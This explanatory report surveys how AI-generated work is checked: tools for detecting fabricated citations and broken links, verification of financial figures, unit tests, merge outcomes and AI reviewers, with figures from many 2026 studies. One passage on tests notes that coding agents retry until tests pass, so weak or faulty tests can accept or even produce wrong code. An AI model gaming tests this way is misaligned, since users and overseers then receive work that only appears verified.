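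All six missed fakes had titles that almost exactly matched a real paper's. In two, most or all authors also matched. The other four passed because of the rule for unreadable fields. If the program had counted those fields as zero, all four would have scored between 60 and 69, in the "partial" range. That change would also lower the scores of real references with unreadable fields, and this test can't show how many of those would then be flagged.

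Every citation in the test was fake, so the test could not measure how often the checker flags real ones, and a program that flagged everything would have had perfect recall. When Semantic Scholar is overloaded and returns nothing, the checker gives the reference a score of 0, which counts as a success on a fake but would be a false alarm on a real reference. The recall figure may also be too high because GPTZero's automatic checker had already flagged all 100 citations, so the set probably lacks fakes that such checkers tend to miss.

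### Five tools on real and fake references

Measuring false alarms requires a mixture of good and bad references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, provide such a set from GESIS, a German social-science institute. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found 71 valid and 33 problematic. Some of the problematic references cite works that nobody could find, and others have wrong titles, authors, venues or DOIs. They then ran five tools on the same references.

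| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Recall | Valid references flagged (of 71) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 28% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the valid ones. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms but missed 15 problematic references, probably in part because it compares only titles and so can't detect wrong authors or a wrong DOI. HalRef flagged valid references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were useless here. This may be because it is designed for PDFs in the layout of one family of conferences.

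The sample is small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references. It includes only 71 valid references, so RefChecker's false-alarm rate on similar material could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 62%. Still, all five tools flagged more than a quarter of the valid references. Prompting a language model to check references doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. The Decoder reports that in a test with another checker, CiteAudit, models such as GPT-5.2 caught many fakes but flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations.

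### Why real references fail to match

Many false alarms arise when the program extracts text from the PDF, before it searches for the cited works. Words can lose the spaces between them, and an entry can be split in two at the end of a page. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) examined 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about AI and classified 939 of them, or 17%, as "phantoms" that led to no known work. Only 48 of the 939 resembled nothing in the databases. İlter attributes 737 to garbled text. The other 154 had a DOI that did not resolve, in at least 33 cases because the extraction had cut it short.

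The 48 citations make up 0.9% of the total, a long way from 17%. Some inventions may be hiding among the 737, though, because İlter sorted the phantoms by similarity score and fake titles often resemble real ones. İlter has since renamed the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

Gaps in the databases cause further false alarms. HalluCiteChecker's standard databases cover computing research and preprints (papers that researchers post online before a journal accepts them), so it will tend to flag a history book or a government report. Using more databases can increase false alarms if the checker treats one failed search as proof that a work doesn't exist. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look up references in three databases, it tended to flag an entry as soon as one of them had no match, and its false-alarm rate was 48%.

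Suppose each of four databases lacks 10% of real works, independently of the others. A checker that flags a reference when any database lacks it will flag 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of real works. A checker that flags a reference only when all four lack it will flag 0.1⁴ = 0.01%. In practice the gaps overlap, since an obscure report is likely to be missing everywhere, but the second rule still wrongly flags far fewer real works.

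New papers are a particular problem because databases take time to add them. Models that judge references from memory are also less reliable on new papers. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 without lookups flagged 41% of the valid references from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

Even when a checker finds the right work, its details may not match the reference. A paper can first appear as a preprint and a year later at a conference, with a new date and sometimes a new title. Russinovich's documentation for *RefChecker* shows a sample report with an error for a reference to "Minh-Thang Luong" because the database lists the same researcher as "Thang Luong". *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study on another subject, reports that RefChecker gave 19 warnings when run on 26 of the paper's own references, all about preprint versions or variant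 venue names. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, most of the suspicious references were also mismatched details, valid variants or ordinary citation mistakes.

False alarms are much rarer when the checker needs no PDF and the real works are well known. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten language models for references, and a checker compared the 69,557 results with three databases and sorted them into confirmed, probable and hallucinated. Naser then had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each group, and it judged 8 of the 75 "hallucinated" ones to be real. Because a language model made these judgements, the count of 8 may be slightly wrong.

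The 8 in 75, or 11%, is the share of flags that were wrong, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of real references that were flagged. The checker failed to confirm about 29,000 references. Even if it had flagged them all and 8 in 75 were real, it would have wrongly flagged about 3,100, or 7% of the real references. On a bibliography with few fakes, a far larger share of its flags would be wrong. The references were also easy to check, because the confirmed works typically had hundreds of citations and so were likely to be in every database.

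### Searching again before raising a flag

A checker can reduce false alarms by looking further when a database search fails. RefChecker does this in three stages, according to Russinovich. It first picks out references that are missing from all five of its databases, that share fewer than 60% of their authors with any known paper, or whose identifier or link leads to a different work. It doesn't pick out a reference just because the year is off by one.

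A language model then searches the web for a page devoted to the work. A mention in another paper's bibliography doesn't count, because that paper may cite the same fake. If the model finds a page, the program compares the title, authors and year again, using the details on that page. A match clears the flag, for example when the database had returned a different edition of the same book. If important details still differ, the flag stays.

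*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used RefChecker to scan papers from four major computing conferences. It counted only cited works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, which excludes the many harmless differences in year and venue that would otherwise be flagged. One large scan cost about 4 cents per paper.

Kim and colleagues tested two ways of combining GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater, their own rule-based program that compares references with databases. When the model could call the program at any point, recall was 98% and the false-alarm rate was 47%. When the program ran first and passed only uncertain entries to the model, recall was 97% and the false-alarm rate was 3.9%. Most valid references never reached the model, so it had far fewer chances to flag them wrongly. Kim and colleagues regard this as a best case because they developed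 the program and the test together. On a second part of their data, the false-alarm rate was about 2 percentage points higher.

Tools that search the web can still raise many false alarms. RefChecker had a false-alarm rate of 51% in the GESIS test, although that test counted any wrongly reported problem, whether it concerned fabrication or only a detail. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference with more than 19,000 submissions, also checked references against several databases and the web, and reports a "significant false positive rate". One example was a cited paper whose foreign-language title the citing authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed a flagged submission before the organisers rejected it.

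The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, ran an automatic check on the final versions of accepted papers. Experts then reviewed every flagged citation, and the conference rejected more than 100 papers that cited nonexistent works. Its statement doesn't give the number of flags the experts dismissed, so the check's precision is unknown. GPTZero has announced that its detector will screen every reference submitted to EMNLP 2026, a related conference, and that senior committee members will verify the flags. A single unverifiable reference may get a paper rejected and all its authors barred from submitting to the conference in 2026 and 2027, so a mistaken flag could have serious consequences if nobody corrects it.

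### How rare fabricated references are

The largest audit of published papers appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. Topaz and colleagues examined 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that the share with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Badalova and Mayr. AI may not have invented all of these references, because businesses that sell fake papers also fabricate them.

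The audit checked 97.1 million references, about 39 per paper, and found 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers, an average of 1.44 per affected paper. In early 2026, one paper in 277 contained a fake. Since 277 papers contain about 10,800 references, about one reference in 7,500 was fake if that average still held. A tool with RefChecker's false-alarm rate of 51% would then flag about 3,800 valid references for every fake one.

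The true base rate may be much higher. The audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and a fake may have neither. Zhao and colleagues, whose study Badalova and Mayr also summarise, instead counted titles they couldn't find in any database and subtracted the share that was already missing before language models became common. They estimated that 0.27% of references in the biomedical archive PubMed Central were fake in 2025, more than 30 times the rate the *Lancet* figures imply for that year. The method assumes that nothing else has made titles harder to find since then.

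The next table applies two measured false-alarm rates to these estimates. RefChecker's rate was 51%, and Kim and colleagues achieved 3.9% by running their program before the model.

| Papers | Share of references that are fake | Valid references flagged per real fake, at 51% | Valid references flagged per real fake, at 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, early 2026 (*Lancet* audit) | 0.013% | 3,800 | 290 |
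| PubMed Central, 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.27% | 187 | 14 |
| arXiv preprints, 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.39% | 130 | 10 |
| SSRN preprints, mostly social science and law, 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.91% | 26 | 2 |

Fake references are more common in some parts of computing research. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found references to non-existent works in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* found such references in 2.3% of the papers at a 2026 conference on computing education.

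Estimates for a single conference can differ widely. Russinovich and colleagues report that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers, which would be about 240, had at least two likely fake citations, while GPTZero confirmed fake citations in only 53. GPTZero's staff verified each case by hand, so its count probably misses some fakes, and Russinovich and colleagues' automatic count probably includes some false alarms.

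An unedited draft from a language model can have a far higher share of fake references than any published collection. In Naser's experiment, the share of references that the checker couldn't confirm ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When a draft has that many fakes, even a tool with many false alarms can save a reviewer time. The models in the experiment had no search tools, and newer systems that look up their sources may do much better.

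### Dead and invented web links

AI research tools often cite web pages instead of papers, and a program can test a link by requesting the page. If the server reports an error, the page may have disappeared or may never have existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) class a broken link as stale if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has a copy of the page, and as invented if it doesn't. This method wrongly classes a link as invented if the page was real but disappeared before the archive saved it.

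Across ten models and research agents, all now old, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Google's research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%. Most of the broken links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed, which suggests it found them through a real search. For four other OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, a web archive had no copy of any of the broken links.

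Rao and colleagues then gave newer models a link checker called urlhealth and let them replace bad links before finishing their answers to 435 questions. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports a 1.8% rate of invented links in GPT-5.1's final answers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6%, but either figure is a large improvement. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

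These results count working links. A model can replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the sentence, and a link checker won't detect the problem.

The checker also couldn't classify about 20% of the links in Claude's final answers, because some sites block automated visitors or require payment. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unclassified links in a real browser, 11% did not lead to existing pages. If the same share applies to Claude's answers, about 2% of all its links were broken but left unclassified, more than the 0.8% that the checker reported as broken.

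## Recomputing numbers and running code

A link can lead to the right document while the number beside it is wrong. Checking numbers and code is harder than it might seem. Computers rarely make arithmetic mistakes, but a program that repeats a calculation first needs the right figures and the right formula. Most of the errors and false alarms below come from choosing the wrong ones.

### Three questions about a number

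An invented company has this income statement, in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 540 | 500 |
| Cost of goods sold | 324 | 310 |
| Gross profit | 216 | 190 |
| Operating expenses | 135 | 120 |
| Operating income | 81 | 70 |
| Interest and tax | 21 | 18 |
| Net income | 60 | 52 |

A check can test whether a number in a draft matches its source, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the number is for the right quantity, period and unit. Each statement below fails one of these tests.

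| Statement about 2025 | Copied correctly? | Calculated correctly? | Right quantity, period and unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $504 million | No, the source has 540 | No calculation | Yes |
| The gross margin was 38% | Yes | No, 216 / 540 = 40% | Yes |
| The operating margin was 40% | Yes | Yes, 216 / 540 = 40% | No, the operating margin is 81 / 540 = 15% |
| Net income was $52 million | Yes | No calculation | No, 52 is the figure for 2024 |

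Suppose the draft presents the whole 2024 column as the results for 2025. Every figure is wrong, but a program that looks up each number and repeats each subtraction finds no fault, because the numbers all appear in the source and the arithmetic is correct: 500 − 310 = 190, 190 − 120 = 70, and 70 − 18 = 52. A table headed "thousands" instead of "millions" would also pass.

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) call these "right number, wrong account" errors in *NumTrace*. They wrote 540 questions about 2,163 US company filings and tested three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each number in an answer was checked first for its value and then for whether it belonged to the right company, concept, period, unit and scope. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *FinVerify* that most of the faulty claims had a value that matched the filing but failed the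 second check.

Guan and colleagues also sorted 190 wrong answers from multi-step financial analyses by agents built on five models. In 145 of them (76%), the evidence was missing, was wrong or didn't support the answer. Another 32 used a wrong definition, formula or interpretation, 8 compared figures that weren't comparable, and 3 used the wrong period. Only 2 contained an error of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity, so repeating the agents' calculations would have caught about 1% of the errors.

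The 76% includes errors other than copying mistakes. For example, one agent queried the wrong income table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. The categories are also rough, because a language model sorted each answer in a single call and no person checked the labels. Numeric errors occur outside finance too, and errors in numeric thresholds were the most common kind in the medical answers that Masimov and colleagues examined.

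### Sums that must hold

In any correct set of accounts, assets equal liabilities plus equity, and net income on the income statement equals net income at the top of the cash flow statement. A rule-based verifier calculates both sides of each equation and flags any difference larger than a set tolerance.

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, measured how many errors a verifier with 15 rules catches in financial statements. The test set, FinVerBench, uses the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements from the annual reports of 43 large US companies. Panda planted one error at a time by raising or lowering a single number, mostly by 0.5% to 20%. The verifier caught 52.8% of the 1,942 planted errors and flagged none of the 43 unaltered sets of statements.

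Its recall depended heavily on the kind of error. It caught all 738 errors that broke a link between two statements, because it had a rule for each of those links, but only 31% of errors in sums within a statement and 14% of mismatches between one year and the next. At the tightest tolerance, 0.01%, the size of an error hardly mattered, because a rule that covers a number catches almost any change to it. Loosening the tolerance to 5% cut recall to 21.5%.

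The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of the checks' accuracy because the clean statements were bound to satisfy the rules. Panda discarded companies whose data broke the basic identities and calculated some missing figures from the others.

Adding rules did not solve the problem, because with 30 rules the verifier flagged every clean statement as well as every error. One of the extra rules equated a company's capital expenditure with its total cash flow from investing, which is wrong for any company that also bought another business that year. The data didn't list such purchases, so the verifier couldn't account for the difference.

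### AI models as checkers of financial statements

An accountant who saw that gap would probably realise that some items were missing. To test whether language models do the same, Panda gave them 105 sets of statements, 43 clean and 62 with one planted error. The prompt listed common accounting relationships, with instructions to check them step by step and ignore small rounding differences. Fourteen models completed the test. A fifteenth run, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, doesn't count because 40 of its 108 requests failed.

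| System | Planted errors caught (of 62) | Clean statements flagged (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | 32 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5 (each) | 62 | 43 |

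Nine of the fourteen models flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements. Seven of those nine flagged every statement, so their verdicts did not separate clean statements from faulty ones. These seven still had an F1 of 0.74, higher than the 0.68 of the rule-based verifier, whose flags were all correct.

The models' arithmetic was mostly right. Panda read the explanations for GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to a real difference between the numbers shown. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and compared that with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion consisted of items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified statement left out, so a calculator would have found the same discrepancy.

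The checklist probably encouraged this mistake because it listed simplified subtotals, and a model that takes the list literally will treat every unlisted item as an error. Panda wrote a second prompt that warns models not to assume the visible items are complete, but has not yet compared the models using it. The checklist can't fully explain the mistake, since MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything under two other prompts.

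Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to the way Panda planted the errors. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Some of the model's explanations mentioned the unusual decimals. When Panda rounded the planted figures to whole millions, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 49 of the 62 errors, a recall of 79.0%, still without a false alarm. Qwen's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. Panda did not run the other models on rounded figures.

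The 79.0% figure is more realistic because an AI that drafts a statement in whole millions will also make its mistakes in whole millions. The false-alarm rate is less certain. There were no false alarms among the 43 clean statements, but with so few statements the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. At that rate, most flags would be wrong if errors were rare.

Claude Sonnet 4 is also older than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged every clean statement. An organisation that upgraded its checker from Claude Sonnet 4 to either newer model without retesting would have gone from no false alarms to a false alarm on every clean statement.

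### Recomputing from tagged company filings

Checking whether a financial statement adds up can't reveal that its figures are for the wrong year. To detect that error, a program needs a separate record of what each number means. US public companies provide one when they file their accounts in XBRL, a format that gives every figure a machine-readable tag with its accounting concept, period and unit. The filing also lists which items add up to each total.

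Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, describe a verifier that uses these tags. In their example, an AI has answered the question "What were Apple's FY2025 total operating expenses?" A language model first identifies the quantity, period and unit that the question requires. The program then takes the formula from a source other than the answer, such as the question, the filing's own list of sums, or a collection of standard definitions. Here the formula adds research and development to selling, general and administrative costs. The program reads both figures from the tags and sets up these conditions, in millions of dollars:

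x₁ = 34,550, x₂ = 27,601, e = x₁ + x₂, and |e − v| ≤ 0.5,

where e is the expected total and v is the AI's answer. The 0.5 allows for rounding to the nearest million. A symbolic solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then checks them. An answer of 62,151 satisfies all four. An answer of 57,467 doesn't, although that number stands in the same table as the total for 2024, and a simple search of the filing would have found it. If the program can't find a needed figure or formula, it gives no verdict.

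Hall and colleagues used VeriFin to check six models' answers to three sets of questions, and it never accepted an answer known to be wrong. Of Qwen3-30B's answers to one of these sets, an AI judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 correct ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones.

VeriFin also rejected many correct answers. The next table covers 600 questions about company filings and leaves out the few answers that got no verdict. Some of the counts are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

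| Model that wrote the answers | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 482 of 482 | 73 of 108 | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92 of 92 | 46 of 501 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 37 of 597 | 8% |

GPT-5.5 made so few mistakes that 37 of the 40 rejections were false alarms. Hall and colleagues traced some of VeriFin's false alarms to the step before the solver. In one case, the program compared a correct answer for the 2025 fiscal year with figures for 2026. The solver is exact, but it tests only the conditions that earlier steps set up.

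These 600 questions also suit VeriFin unusually well, because the researchers built them from the same lists of sums that VeriFin uses. VeriFin gave no verdict on 20 of GPT-5.5's answers to 67 questions from FinanceBench, an older set that relies more on definitions.

FinVerify, built by Guan and colleagues, extends this approach. Besides the source and the arithmetic, it checks whether a document was public at the relevant date, whether the figures are comparable, and whether the formula fits the question. It accepts an answer only if it passes every applicable check. On Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the 600 questions, it rejected 94 of 96 wrong numerical answers, accepted one, and wrongly rejected 17 correct ones. For most of these answers, it recalculated the total directly, without a solver, so the independent figures and formula seem to matter more than the solver.

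Multi-step analyses were much harder. FinVerify checked 357 such answers, including the 190 wrong ones described earlier. It accepted 21 wrong answers, compared with 120 for an AI judge. But it rejected 65 of the 167 correct answers and gave no verdict on another 33, so only 69 correct answers passed. A reviewer checking every answer that FinVerify did not accept would read 267 of the 357. The result may overstate how well FinVerify works, because Guan and colleagues designed the checks after studying the same 190 errors. The AI judge also did not have access to the filing tables that FinVerify used.

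### A different check for each type of claim

Most reports mix calculated figures with dates, names and comparisons, and no single method suits them all. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sorts the claims in a financial answer into six types and checks each differently. It compares a plain number with the matching table cell and looks up a cited regulation in a database. For a calculated figure, such as a gross margin, it picks one of 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from the tables, and recalculates the result with a tolerance of 0.5%.

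According to the paper's abstract, existing detectors, which treat all claims alike, miss 43% of computational errors. The figure comes from testing one general-purpose source checker, FActScore, on 200 claims. FActScore caught 57% of the errors, while FinGround caught all of them. The two systems differ in several other ways, including how they split the text and find evidence, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of recalculation alone.

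FinGround didn't repeat its perfect recall in a four-week trial either. In that trial, 24 financial analysts reported 27 errors that the system had missed, 56% of which involved calculated figures. In several cases, the system had not retrieved the numbers it needed for the calculation.

Any check with a tolerance has trouble catching small errors. If the true gross margin is 40%, a program that allows for rounding will accept 40.1%, even if the difference is a mistake. FinGround's recall was 71.4% on 50 claims whose wrong values were within 5% of the truth, compared with 90.2% on the full test set. Numerical thresholds raised recall on these claims to 89% but added 8.3 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. The answers in the main test came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and newer models may make a different mix of errors.

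### Extracting the numbers before computing

When a report has no tagged data, a program has to read the numbers from the text, and a misread number causes a convincing false alarm. Suppose a table in a PDF lists 120 and 80 with a total of 200. If the program reads the 80 as 30, it will report that the table adds up to 150 instead of 200.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, a system that reviews scientific papers. In its numerics module, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 separately read the paper and list the numerical statements worth checking. For each statement, they choose one of eleven checks, such as whether a column matches its total or whether percentages add up to 100. They also quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper, including the number, and copy the number exactly as printed.

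The program keeps a statement only if both models gave the same quotation, check and number. A third model, GPT-4.1, then reads the quotation without seeing the extracted number and reports the number it finds there. Fixed Python code does the arithmetic only if this number matches too. Two models from different companies are unlikely to misread the same number in the same way, so a discrepancy in the arithmetic probably comes from the paper.

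Requiring agreement also excludes statements found by only one model from the calculation, so GPT-5.5 reads the whole paper once more to look for numerical errors that the extraction missed. The report marks these findings as not mechanically verified.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The numerical errors ranged from a change in the second decimal place to percentages that added up to more than 100.

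| System | Numerical errors caught, astrophysics | Numerical errors caught, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions, no code | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions, no code | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long instructions | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 42.2% | 42.2% |

Skepthical caught no more numerical errors than a single call to GPT-5.5 with similar instructions. But when Skepthical flags an error by running a calculation, a reviewer can rerun that calculation, whereas GPT-5.5 alone gives only an explanation. Skepthical's detection rates include errors found by its other parts, so they don't measure the numerics module by itself.

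Being able to run code helped Claude on astrophysics, but only when the prompt led it to run code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts on the astrophysics papers when given the long instructions, and none when given the one-sentence prompt.

### Spreadsheets and static analysis

A spreadsheet can show the right number and still contain an error. If a cell for gross profit contains the typed number 216 instead of a formula, it will stay at 216 when someone corrects the revenue. A program can detect this by raising revenue from 540 to 640 and checking that gross profit rises by 100. It can also compare neighbouring formulas and flag a total that adds rows 2 to 8 when the totals beside it add rows 2 to 9. Neither test would detect a revenue figure from the wrong year.

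Asking a language model to read the spreadsheet is a weak substitute for recomputing the numbers. Panda cites a 2026 benchmark, FinSheet-Bench, in which the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 82.4% of questions correctly overall but only 48.6% on complex financial spreadsheets.

Comparing formulas without recalculating them is a simple form of static analysis, which examines code without running it. In software, static analysis can find a misspelled variable name, a number where the program expects text, or a call to a library function that doesn't exist, which is the programming equivalent of an invented reference. It covers code that rarely runs, but it usually has no information about what the program is supposed to calculate. For example, it would not flag a function that divides gross profit by revenue, even if the user asked for the operating margin.

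### What a passed test shows

A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a function should return operating income as a percentage of revenue. The first test uses an income of 15 and revenue of 100, so the correct result is 15. A faulty function that ignores revenue and returns the income passes this test. A second test uses an income of 81 and revenue of 540. The correct result is again 15, but the faulty function returns 81 and fails. Passing a test shows that the program gave the expected answer for that input, but does not guarantee correct answers for other inputs.

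Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how often weak tests accept wrong code. HumanEval is a set of 164 small programming tasks, each with a few tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same tasks. Iyengar treated a program as wrong if it failed the larger set of tests. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by this share. Ten models showed the same pattern on another set of tasks, MBPP.

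A likely explanation is that a weak model's faulty programs often fail on any input, while a stronger model's mistakes affect only unusual cases that a short test misses. Suppose Vicuna got 90 of 100 programs wrong and GPT-4o got 10 wrong. At the measured rates, about one of Vicuna's wrong programs and three of GPT-4o's would pass the short test. GPT-4o's passing programs would still be right more often, because it wrote far more correct programs. All the models in this comparison are old, and the larger test set may miss some errors.

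Coding agents often try again until the tests pass, which makes weak tests more costly. Iyengar gives a formula for the chance that a passing program is correct. If each attempt at a task is correct with probability p, and the tests pass correct programs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then

chance that a passing program is correct = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p)).

If tests pass every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, and 20% of attempts are correct, then 71% of passing programs are correct. On a harder task, where only 2% of attempts are correct, 17% of passing programs are correct. Further attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change these percentages. An agent that retries until a program passes will eventually deliver one for the harder task, but it will usually be wrong.

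Some checks use a language model to judge a code change without running it, and these can reject correct changes. Iyengar studied one such judge on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects. A coding agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs when it submitted its first attempt. When the judge filtered these attempts at a threshold of 0.5, the share fell to 25.1% because the judge rejected nearly a quarter of the correct fixes.

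### When the tests themselves are wrong

A test can also reject correct code. If a bug report asks for an error message and the test expects one exact wording, a program with an equally good message will fail. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how the makers of SWE-bench Verified tried to prevent this. They collected code changes that had resolved a reported bug and kept those with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Software engineers then removed tasks with vague descriptions or overly strict tests.

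Many faulty tests survived this screening. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited part of the set and announced in February 2026 that the set was no longer useful as a measure. Many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions, and some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. A failed test therefore flags a possible fault in either the code or the test. An agent that keeps editing its code until a faulty test passes may replace a correct solution with a wrong one.

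### Passing tests and getting merged

Software maintainers may refuse code that passes its tests but is hard to read, duplicates an existing function or alters unrelated files. Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) therefore grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them into the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

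Real projects also turn down AI-written changes for many reasons besides failed tests. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined bug fixes by AI agents that maintainers had closed without merging. Failed tests explained 59 of these cases (18.1%). In another 16, the agent revised its fix after a review and the maintainers still rejected it. Some fixes were unnecessary because another change had already solved the problem. Still, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged changes failed more automated checks than merged ones did. They also tended to be larger and to touch more files.

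Whether a change gets merged is an imperfect measure of quality too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. In one, maintainers merged most changes written by Claude Code, but nearly half only after a person had revised them. Another looked at 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards. Merging also depends on who proposed the change. In a study of 659,501 proposed changes from 2014, before coding agents existed, an author's earlier work on a project and personal ties to its maintainers raised the chance of a merge more than including tests did. A later study found that projects merged 37% of the changes proposed by bots and 73% of those proposed by people.

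## AI reviewers that read the whole deliverable

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a program that calls one many times, that receives the entire deliverable and returns a list of comments, usually each attached to a quoted passage. It is meant to catch problems in documents that no single test covers, as a maintainer can by reading a whole code change.

### Faults that span a document

A hypothetical market report recommends launching a drink nationwide because 70% of the 400 people in a survey liked it. Both numbers match the survey data, so a check of individual claims passes them. But according to a passage twelve pages earlier, all 400 were regular customers of the company's cafés. The survey method doesn't suit the question, and the recommendation goes further than the results allow, but a reviewer has to connect the two passages to notice.

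Documents can also contradict themselves. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, give the example of a financial report that puts growth in passenger numbers at 10.9% near the start and 5.7% in a later table. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) inserts such contradictions into papers, for instance by changing a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in the abstract but not in the results. In other papers it strengthens a claim, changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

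The simplest AI reviewer puts the whole document into one prompt and asks for every problem. OpenAIReview, an open-source tool, instead goes through the document one passage at a time. With each passage, the model receives the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims so far. A second model call adds anything new to the summary, and a last step merges duplicate comments. In the market report, the summary could include the detail about regular customers, so the model would have it when checking the recommendation. If the summary left it out, the model would probably miss the fault.

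### Planted errors in scientific papers

Most measurements of AI reviewers come from tests on scientific papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* tested a range of models and two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, on ten psychology papers with ten errors planted in each.

| System | Run in (2026) | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 51 |
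| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 31 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | June | 52 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 20 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 13 |

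Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, because they missed different ones. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, the author had deleted the statements that the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured.

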